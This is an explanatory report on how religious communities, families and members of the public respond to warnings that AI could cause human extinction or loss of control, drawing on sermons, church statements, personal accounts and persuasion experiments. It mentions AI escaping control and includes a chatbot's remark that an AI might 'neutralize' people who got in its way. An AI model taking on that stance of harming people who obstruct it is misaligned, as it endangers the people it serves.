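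In Christianity Today (2026), Lifeway's director described caution as "an instinctive reaction to new things". If so, some of the concern should fade as people get used to AI. A pastor and IT engineer writing in The Believe Journal recalls that some Christians once feared electricity, electric guitars in church and the internet, and now use all of them, but he or she thinks AI differs in scale and may be the most powerful invention in history. Barna and Lifeway conducted their surveys before the incidents of summer 2026, so the results cannot show how believers reacted to the warnings that followed.

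### A sermon on AI and Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, warned his congregation in a Sunday sermon that "AI wants to be God", Tim Higgins reports in a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, which tells of disasters and a final struggle between good and evil, and then explained how powerful AI surveillance would be in that struggle. Members of his church of about 150 people had been asking him about AI. Hutchinson, who has preached for roughly 50 years, says he hears more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy.

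Hutchinson is ready for the rapture, when many evangelicals believe Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. He told Higgins that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", but that it bothers him for the people who aren't ready. He also hopes AI will find cures for illnesses, and he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

Hutchinson seems surer than most AI researchers that terrible events are coming and that AI will play a part in them, but he feels little fear for himself. He also doesn't want to slow AI down, which makes sense if the danger is that people will meet the end unprepared, since preaching can do more about that than regulation.

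Readers of prophecy disagree about whether and where AI appears in the Bible. Some Christians think a verse in the Book of Daniel about people going here and there to increase knowledge refers to AI. In the blog post *Beware of Artificial Intelligence in the Church*, from American Faith & Freedom, the author finds that unlikely and sees a closer match in chapter 13 of Revelation, in which an image of a beast receives breath, speaks, and has people killed if they refuse to worship it.

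Revelation 13 is open to many readings. It describes a talking image that has people killed, which is easy to connect with AI. It also contains the "mark of the beast", which some Americans recently saw in COVID-19 vaccines. Someone alarmed because AI fits the prophecy could ask how many other things have fitted it.

Bad news about AI fits especially easily into some Christians' beliefs. Premillennialists expect conditions in the world to get worse before Jesus returns, so a warning that AI may cause a catastrophe roughly matches what they already expect. Postmillennialists expect conditions to get better first. Pew found that 20% of US adults hold the premillennialist view and 3% hold the postmillennialist one.

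Hutchinson has noticed this in his own church. He told Higgins that the more people outside it predict doom, the more others conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. AI researchers who issue warnings on purely technical grounds may therefore strengthen someone's belief in Revelation. If that person later agrees with the researchers, the agreement adds nothing to the technical case, because it came partly from the researchers' own warnings.

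### British Christians on the extinction warnings

In September 2026, when British newspapers were full of warnings about extinction, the Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now asked several scientists and ministers for their views. Its article *AI takeover* quotes five of them, and none expects AI to wipe out humanity.

Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was suspicious because AI companies had begun to call for caution just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of bad people. Neither reason has much to do with religion, and plenty of secular sceptics also distrust the companies' motives or worry more about misuse.

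Christian belief matters more to the biophysicist David Watts's argument. He calls the idea that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialists think the human mind is entirely physical, which suggests engineers could eventually build something that does whatever a mind does. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul has a reason to doubt this. However, the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on AI having an inner life.

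Watts also points out that robots need electricity, while humanity lived without it for millennia. That is a good reason to think some people could survive a long power cut, but it doesn't show that they could cut the power to a system trying to stop them. He adds that superintelligent robots would probably split into factions and threaten one another with destruction, though such a conflict might harm people too.

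Both ministers answered with the story of the Tower of Babel from the Book of Genesis. In it, people start to build a tower that will reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language and scattering them. David Wilkinson, who is also an astrophysicist, takes the story as a warning about people who use technology to win fame and to find security without God. He sees hype in the promises of AI companies and in the fears of politicians and the media, and concludes that "we need to tread carefully". Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, sees the same overreach in AI today but also finds hope in the story, because humanity survives the builders' failure and God still has plans for it.

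The newspaper chose these five people, and most of them are Christians who work on science or technology. Ordinary churchgoers in Britain may well be more frightened, or may not have thought about the subject.

### The pope and other religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV also wrote about the Tower of Babel in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI. In a passage quoted by Mint, he warns against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means", where "the other" means other people. The danger in this passage is dehumanization, which could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted. A Catholic can therefore share the pope's alarm while rejecting the whole argument about misaligned AI.

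According to another passage of the encyclical, quoted in The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*, AI systems have no body, do not feel joy or pain, and have no moral conscience. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports a similar view, though Samuel also warns that AI has revived an old human urge to play God. Some believers may find it comforting that a machine can never be a person. But the same teaching can frighten someone who already thinks very capable AI systems are coming, because such a system without a conscience is close to what people who fear AI have in mind.

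American evangelical leaders have also started from human dignity. The National Association of Evangelicals, which represents many US denominations, bases its case for AI laws on the verses in Genesis that say God made people in his own image, and it asks for policies that protect the most vulnerable. Its president, Walter Kim, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "we must shape AI before it shapes us", a line quoted in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026). The association then published a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026. Southern Baptist leaders focused more on church life in the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (Lifeway Christian Resources, 2026), which advises ministers to seek wisdom, defend human dignity and oppose deception.

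Kim had also signed a joint statement on AI ethics with other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome in October 2025. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists the statement's five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. According to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, the signatories also want AI to stay under human control. This comes closest to the fear of existential risk, though "human control" can also mean only that a doctor or a judge should be able to overrule a computer.

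Some of the same leaders met again in Athens in May 2026. Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026) reports that Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, wanted AI to have a "moral compass" and presented research on religious bias in AI systems. Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies said that a few people hold the power of AI, although it could empower many. The American Security Foundation organized both meetings, so some of the agreement between these leaders may reflect whom it invited.

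Leaders who speak of dignity, bias and concentrated power are clearly concerned about AI and make influencing it a high priority. We can infer little from this about how likely they think extinction is. We can infer even less about their congregations, who might be calmer than their leaders, as in Barna's poll, or more frightened.

Muslims had the highest average scores on all five beliefs that Billet and colleagues measured, and their expectation of the end of the world seemed to grow stronger with age. A Muslim who believes that the end is near and that humans will help cause it might take a warning about AI very seriously. But those who also believe that God decides the outcome might be less willing to support drastic measures. The survey did not include Buddhists or Hindus. StudyFinds notes that beliefs about the end may work differently in traditions that see time as a cycle, in which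 the end of one world need not be the end of everything.

### How the same belief can calm or alarm

The belief that God controls history is a common reason for calm. *AI will not have the final word over humanity*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Christian Post, takes its title from the idea that Jesus Christ will have the final word. A group of evangelicals made a similar point in a 2019 statement of principles, declaring that "Christians must not fear the future". A Southern Baptist research institute released the statement, and The Christian Post described it in *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*.

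A believer who is certain that humanity will exist until Christ returns can put the chance of extinction by AI at zero without considering any technical arguments. But even a believer who takes the Bible literally has no guarantee against other enormous disasters, since Revelation describes plagues that kill a third of humanity. The belief also allows for a future in which people survive but lose control.

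Other believers think God foretold the disaster as well as allowing it. They consider it more likely but fear it less, because they believe they know how it will end. Hutchinson's sermon is an example. A technical argument for the risk would affect his calm differently from the Christian Post's, though the two may look the same to an outsider. Someone who thinks God will prevent the catastrophe has to reject the argument, while Hutchinson can accept it as confirmation of his beliefs.

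*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016) reports five experiments that give some support to the idea that religious people can accept a forecast of humanity's end because it threatens them less. In the first two, participants read an article making such a forecast, and firm believers in an immortal soul, which extinction would not destroy, resisted it less than the others. In the other three, the researchers got participants thinking about symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's children, work or country. Extinction would leave nobody to remember a person's work, and thinking about this kind of immortality made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

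Lifshin, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that belief in the soul protects people psychologically and enables them to accept such scenarios. If this is right, a religious person's calm isn't necessarily a sign of denial, and that person might even be more willing than an atheist to look at the evidence. The experiments don't settle the matter for AI, since the published keywords include global warming but not AI. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign belief in a soul, and believers may differ from others in many ways.

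Trust in God can also be a reason to act. The Believe Journal article quotes the biblical line that God has not given us "a spirit of fear", and argues from it that Christians should neither panic nor ignore what is happening. It also asks who will help shape ethical AI if the church does not. *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a religion blogger's post on Patheos, says that AI is not Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that readers should be concerned about the humans in charge of it. Readers who accept this may become less afraid of AI itself and more worried about the people who control it.

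It is not clear how many believers hear any of this in church. By October 2026 the question had reached the Christian press. In *Is AI going to kill us?* (Ross, 2026), Bobby Ross, the editor of a newspaper for Churches of Christ, recounts asking a ministry technologist whether AI was going to kill us all. In Lifeway's survey a year earlier, however, 42% of churchgoers agreed that they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, and 43% disagreed. About half of those under 50 wanted one, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over.

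## Families and friends

Relatives and friends hear about AI risk from someone they know well, often over a meal. Unlike a minister, who usually speaks to a whole congregation, that person is waiting for an answer. Many people who give these warnings have written about how the conversations went, but their listeners have written much less.

### Conversations at home

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who speaks and writes about AI risk, has described a conversation he has fairly often. A friend asks what he has been up to lately. He answers honestly, and the bleaker his answer gets, the kinder the friend becomes. This annoys Häggström, because the friend doesn't believe in the danger and is trying to help with his state of mind instead.

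Häggström has tried changing the subject, but he thinks the risk is too important to avoid. When he talks about what governments could do, friends ask about China, Trump and market forces. These questions are hard even for someone who wants an answer, so a friend who is only playing devil's advocate can easily win the argument. He has also told friends outright that they are talking past each other, and at least once the conversation turned sour. He later attributed most of the friction to his friends' condescension, but he didn't blame them for it. He thought he would probably sound condescending too if a deeply religious person feared that a sibling would burn in hell and asked him for advice based on that fear.

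Two fathers reacted more strongly to practical concerns than to warnings of catastrophe. One forum user told their father, a software engineer, that AI might take over, and he seemed unbothered. When the user mentioned on another day that AI might be better than humans at software engineering in five to ten years, he became visibly worried about his job. Another user told their father that they didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades, but he was far more horrified when he later learned that his child wasn't saving for retirement.

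These similar reactions may have different causes. The software engineer had to believe a claim about AI before he could worry about his job, and he knew enough about programming to judge it. The other father could be horrified without believing anything about AI, because his child was risking poverty in old age for a strange idea. His reaction resembles that of Häggström's friends.

In *How to explain AI risk EA concepts to family and friends*, a computer science student recounts telling their mother about plans for a PhD. The student was getting involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and mentioned reducing existential risks. "Whoa, existential risks?" the mother asked. The student backtracked, saying it might not be that bad, but admitted after another question that AI could kill off humanity. The mother said "Whoa!" again, and they changed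 the subject.

The student regretted making a poor first impression and didn't want people to think they had joined a doomsday cult. We can't tell from "Whoa!" whether the mother was alarmed about AI or about her child. Clearer accounts of regret are hard to find. In a comment on another post, one person said they had "ruined Greek Easter", apparently by raising the subject, but gave no details.

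The wife of the writer W. F. Twyman is one of the few listeners whose own words are on record. Twyman recounts in *We Saw Different Futures* that in early 2026 he shared with her an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that covered cures for cancer, bioweapons and AI that escapes control. She called it "definitely very concerning", then wrote about people losing their jobs, defaulting on mortgages and being unable to afford private school. She also wondered whether people in AI were predicting job losses to keep a financial bubble from bursting. Twyman, meanwhile, was thinking about the future of civilization. His wife would have told a pollster that AI worried her, but nothing she wrote was about extinction.

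Neil Steinberg, a Chicago Sun-Times columnist, was more sceptical when he heard from his neighbours. One told him how worried she was, and another was storing freeze-dried food. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg jokes about whether AI is going to eat all the food, then asks Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill people. When it answers that an AI might "neutralize" people who got in its way, he again asks how. His question is reasonable, since a neighbour's stock of food shows that she is afraid but not what she expects to happen.

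Other worried people keep quiet for a long time. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a parent writes that they fear their son may not reach adulthood but avoid talking about it, mostly out of horror and a wish not to upset others. *A personal letter on transformative AI* is by an employee of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who had worked on AI risk for a couple of years before it began to feel real. When they went home for Passover, they could no longer sit through normal conversations without mentioning it, and they wrote their family a letter.

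At Thanksgiving 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious dangers, sent his family a much more frightening letter. According to InKhabar's *2027 में Covid से बड़ी तबाही! बचा कर रखें खाना और कैश*, a Hindi news report, he wrote that it was the first Thanksgiving when he wasn't sure they would live to see the next. He thought that, unless AI development slowed a great deal, the chance that humanity would die out or lose power before the end of 2030 was like a coin toss. He suggested keeping about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking failed. A relative could follow that advice while rejecting nearly everything else in the letter. Neither the report nor the Coefficient Giving employee's post describes how the family responded.

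### How a relative differs from a stranger

People who hear a stranger's warning know little about the speaker's past, but a mother remembers her son's earlier enthusiasms. She has some reason to discount what he says about AI if he was just as certain last year about a diet or an investment, and a reason to listen if he doesn't panic easily.

Trust in a person doesn't always extend to what they say. *Coping with an antagonistic climate* reports interviews with climate scientists, some of whom had relatives who thought that scientists invent problems to get funding. When the interviewees defended the honesty of their field, these relatives often replied, "well, I don't mean you". The parents of an AI safety researcher could likewise love and trust their child but still doubt the field's warnings about AI.

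Both sides also know that a disagreement can damage the relationship. Many of the climate scientists avoided the subject with their families for this reason. *'They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It'* cites earlier research that found some environmentalists did the same. In a reply to the student with the worried mother, another person said they were afraid of looking weird in front of their parents, though this fear rarely stopped them from talking about the subject with anyone else.

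As a result, relatives may hear a weaker version of the argument than strangers do. The student began to retreat after one "Whoa". Listeners may also hide their reactions. One forum user compares talking about AI risk to evangelism, where people respond to a friend's attempt to convert them with sympathy but don't take the belief seriously, and grow less kind if the friend keeps trying. This sympathy can be hard to tell from agreement.

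Families also come back to the subject. Someone who laughs at a sister's concerns will probably hear about them again, whereas someone who laughs at a public talk may never think about it again. One forum user reported that their parents, both about 65, dismissed the danger for more than five years, then became convinced it was serious after reading a 13-page chapter by the philosopher Toby Ord. The user doesn't say what else changed in those years, so the chapter may not have been the only cause.

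Perhaps the biggest difference between relatives and strangers is that relatives share plans. A couple who agree that humanity may not survive the next decade may have to discuss their pension, their careers and whether to have another child. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes recalls a man who cheerfully explained that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. For the next few weeks, Tobes wondered whether to put less money into a pension too. Jurkovic warned his family that the coming years could upset plans for study, work and starting a family.

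This gives relatives a motive to reject the claim, but also a good reason to want strong evidence before acting on it. If a couple spend their savings and the catastrophe never comes, they will be poor. Even some worried writers think people should keep planning for a normal future. TheZvi, in *AI*, advises against taking on debt or other long-term problems, since even the shortest forecasts leave enough time for people to suffer the consequences. The father who was horrified about the retirement savings may therefore have been giving sensible advice, whatever he thought of AI.

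Shared circumstances can also make a warning more convincing. *Feelings about the end of the world* mentions a friend for whom the risk "only really clicked" in conversation with someone in a similar family situation. Seeing that person's reaction affected the friend in a way that talking to others had not.

### Who writes these accounts

Nearly all these accounts come from worried people who write on forums, so they cannot show how often families react in each way. People are also less likely to post about a relative who listened calmly and changed the subject. Häggström asked for comments preferably only from readers who already accepted the risk, because replies from doubters would probably create more of the friction he was describing. That is understandable, but it leaves out his friends' side of the conversation, and they may have had objections that he remembers as condescension.

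The forum writers don't agree with one another either. One estimates that explaining the risk directly excites about 20% of people and frightens the other 80%. Another finds ordinary people surprisingly open to the argument. A third says people often call it neat and start talking about the weather. All three may be describing their own acquaintances accurately, but none gives data.

Twyman and Steinberg are useful partly because they weren't trying to warn anybody, but two writers can't balance all the other accounts. Families also argue about AI for reasons other than extinction. Omni's *Efter Trump och abort*, a Swedish summary of a Wired report, describes Sophie, a 27-year-old in North Carolina who fears that AI will make people worse at thinking for themselves. She was dreading Thanksgiving with relatives who love the technology. Matt Lundquist, a New York psychologist, says such arguments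 are often more about the generations' different prospects than about AI. By then the topic was familiar enough for US public radio to carry an item by Roose and Newton (2026), *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*.

### Parents, children and climate change

Researchers have measured how families and friends influence people's views of climate change, which, like AI risk, is a large danger that many people hear about before they see it. No comparable study of how families talk about AI risk seems to exist.

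The more direct test is an experiment in coastal North Carolina by Lawson and colleagues (2019). They randomly assigned 26 science teachers to teach a new climate course or their usual lessons. The pupils on the course, aged 10 to 14, did four classroom activities and a local field project, and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The course involved no contact between teachers and parents. The researchers surveyed parents at the beginning and end of the school year, and analysed answers from 292 parents in 238 families.

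On a scale from −8 to +8, parents' concern about climate change rose in both groups, but by an average of 4.29 points more among those whose children took the course. In the regression, which adjusts for the change in the child's own concern, how much the family discussed the subject, and other factors, the difference was 1.57 points. That is still a noticeable shift for adults who never attended the lessons. Parents also tended to change more in families that talked more about climate change.

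The larger figure is harder to believe. The children on the course gained only 2.05 points more than other children, so the figure would mean their parents moved about twice as far as the children did. Five teachers withdrew, citing teaching time lost to a hurricane, and four of them were in the group assigned to the new course. Only 42.9% of eligible households responded. Every teacher taught the course in the second year, so there was no comparison group for that year's families.

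Lawson and colleagues report that fathers and conservative parents, who had been the least concerned at first, changed the most, and that daughters influenced their parents more than sons did. These differences are the study's most hopeful result for anyone with a sceptical father, but they are also among its least certain. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance. In the regression table, the estimate of children's additional influence is about 1.8 times its standard error for conservatives, 1.1 times for fathers and 1.4 times for parents of daughters, although the table marks all three as statistically significant.

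For *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (2019), Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,263 American adults in early 2015 and contacted them again about seven months later, when 72% responded. Participants said how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, and what percentage of climate scientists they thought accepted that humans were causing it.

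People who talked about the subject more at the start gave higher estimates of scientific agreement later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier estimates. The effect was small, with a difference of one standard deviation in discussion associated with a later difference of 0.08 standard deviations in perceived agreement. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that would be a difference of two points. Higher estimates of agreement were in turn associated with more worry, but the effect of discussion on worry through perceived agreement was only 0.018 standard deviations. People who thought scientists agreed also went on to discuss the subject more, so the influence ran in both directions.

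Goldberg and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which talking and learning reinforce each other. But they did not assign anyone to have a conversation. People who talk about global warming may also follow the news more closely, and could have learned about the scientific agreement there. The article doesn't report which groups changed most, so it cannot confirm Lawson's results for fathers and conservatives.

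Both studies seem to conflict with the experience of the climate scientists in *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, none of whom could remember changing a sceptic's mind. But the results could all be correct. A survey can easily detect a small average shift over several months that a daughter would find hard to notice. The scientists were also recalling people who firmly rejected the science, whereas many of the parents in North Carolina were moderates or liberals with no strong objection to overcome.

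These results may not carry over to AI. The children in Lawson's experiment had taken a school course with a field project and local examples such as wildlife, while someone who brings up AI at Thanksgiving usually has one evening and no local examples. Lawson and colleagues think children are persuasive partly because politics influences their views of climate change less than it influences adults' views. That would be less of an advantage on a subject that doesn't divide adults by party. The worried person in the AI accounts is also usually an adult, and parents may listen more readily to a 12-year-old talking about homework than to an adult son who has stopped saving for retirement.

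Families may not discuss AI risk often enough for small effects to add up. Even with climate change, 64% of Americans said in 2020 that they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, according to a survey cited in *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*. Campaigners are trying to encourage more conversations about AI, and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* offers advice on starting them.

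The way conversation raised worry in the study by Goldberg and colleagues also depends on experts agreeing. People who talked about global warming learned that nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are causing it, and this made them more worried. An accurate report of AI researchers' views would have to include the wide disagreement that the AI Impacts surveys found.

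## Newcomers tested before and after: a Harvard talk and online experiments

Researchers have asked people to estimate the risk from AI before and after hearing the argument for it, to measure how much their opinions change. They have done this in a lecture hall and online, and the results range from a large jump in the median estimate to almost no change.

### An evening at Harvard

At the Harvard talk, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes summarising the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for the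 last 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares asked the audience the AI Impacts question about extinction or loss of power, but told them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The abstract reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%.

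Most listeners' answers didn't change, even though the median rose 20 points. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range before and after the talk, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The average rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can jump further than the average when people choose from a few ranges.

Those who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who said they had known a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among the 31 people with moderate knowledge and three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares omit the one person who had heard nothing before from their breakdown, but the totals imply that this person's estimate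 also rose.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow up the counterarguments. But only two of the ten moved, so there may be nothing to explain.

Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the argument gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard little. This is puzzling, because if the argument has a lasting effect, those who already knew it should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who keep reading also find good objections. Or the people who knew little about AI risk but chose to spend an evening at a lecture with that title may already have been worried, which would make them unlike newcomers elsewhere.

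Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the event itself could have influenced the answers. People whose opinions had just changed might decide that they hadn't known much before, while people who had heard nothing new might call themselves well informed. Both effects would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and 0.8 points among those who had known a little beforehand. People whose risk estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. That may be right, but an hour with a fluent speaker can make people surer of a conclusion whether or not it is true.

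Before the talk, 93% of people already agreed with the 2023 statement, so the talk had less room to change the priority they gave the problem. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%.

Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, 13 were retired, and half worked outside academia, so they were not a typical Harvard crowd either. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the published figures overstate its effect.

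### Short arguments online

AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, tested short written arguments on members of the American public. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four polls with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again.

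In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and only seven raised it, often after rating the argument as fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. That is roughly 100 people against 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

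AI Impacts did not randomly choose who would see counterarguments, and the first poll was tiny, so the reversal might have another cause. But the explanation makes sense, because someone who reads a frightening claim followed by reasons to doubt it finishes on the doubts. At Harvard, by contrast, Kestin put his objections to a speaker who could answer them. One commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which would make the text a little more like a conversation.

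One of the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, though AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling. Some of them may have just agreed that AI will make a lot of music, but two of the real arguments did worse than this one at raising people's estimates.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, although people worried about AI constantly use it in public. Another commenter pointed out that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, which means many of them were learning that experts considered extinction less likely than they did. The 2023 statement avoided this problem because it had famous signatories and gave no probabilities.

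The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, ahead of those about AI systems as dangerous new agents. But only about 45 people read each argument, so another poll could easily rank them differently.

The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably in part because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. Those who chose from a row of buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. With answers this erratic, an average change of one or two points is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded.

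The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, found a larger change after showing people news articles and videos. Alexia Georgiadis carried out the study, which Otto (2023) describes in *Paper Summary*. She recruited ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Each group saw a different item, such as a warning by Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or an opinion piece in the Washington Post. On average, participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

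Georgiadis also asked people, before and after, to rank the events they thought could cause human extinction. She counted a person as more aware if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it. The share who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and averaged 40%. This is a generous test, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction has AI fresh in their mind. Even so, about 60% of participants didn't add AI to their list or move it up.

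Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. A CNN clip did especially well, and one reader of the summary credited the reputation of Stephen Hawking, who had warned about AI. Another replied that most of the clip is an interview with the film-maker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. The ten items differed in length, speaker and content as well as format, so the study can't show why some worked better than others.

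In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Worry can therefore rise along with the estimated probability, at least for the few minutes between two sets of questions. Neither round had a comparison group that read about something else.

The idea was probably newer to participants in those early studies than it would be to participants today. When the Observatory asked Americans in December 2022 to name three possible causes of human extinction, only 7% included AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had reached 34% after the summer of 2026. The post warns that this is a rough measure and that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

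### From three-minute texts to headlines

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports the most impressive figures, but its test was the weakest. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of why AI systems take goals literally and seek resources, an analogy involving an eight-year-old, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

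Wilson did not measure concern beforehand but asked people to judge their own change, and he gave them three ways to say "more concerned" but only one to say "less". Twenty of the 100 were his friends and relatives. He thanks them for listening to him talk about AI for months, and says some may have been "too polite to tell me to stop". That politeness could also have affected their answers.

Wilson calls it a definitive finding that short texts can influence concern, and cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate impact. But he calculated that number by comparing the four texts with one another, so it measures how much their results differed, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

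The story about losing control scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest. In conversation, however, Wilson had often found that explanation effective with people who said AI was just a machine without desires. If the low score isn't due to chance, the reason may be that the survey gave people the explanation whatever their doubts were, while in conversation he could save it for someone who had raised that objection.

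The largest and most careful test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the subject would differ between groups.

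Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of readers moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

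The online experiments showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

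Oddly, they rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room above "very serious" for the end of humanity, or perhaps people were imagining a milder outcome. The question about capability was also imprecise. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, but someone can think AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one.

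### Extinction against jobs and children

A message can raise someone's estimate without making them want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

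Overall, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. But existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups, so the abstract's description of it as the weakest theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

This method shows which messages people prefer over others, but not whether any message would persuade them, whatever its rank. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower the average. A single message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health score. Without it, the theme would have scored about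 zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation. They take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope that the same warnings would work on others. But the result also supports their proposed strategy of winning support through everyday concerns and then using it to obtain rules that would help prevent a catastrophe too.

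They offer three psychological reasons why extinction does so badly. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, so they defend their existing worldview and dismiss the reminder. This would explain why people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but also reject it.

The message test itself gives some reason to doubt this. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than the ones about existential risk. Messages about children did very well, although people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, it is hard to see why they would do so only when the cause was a future AI.

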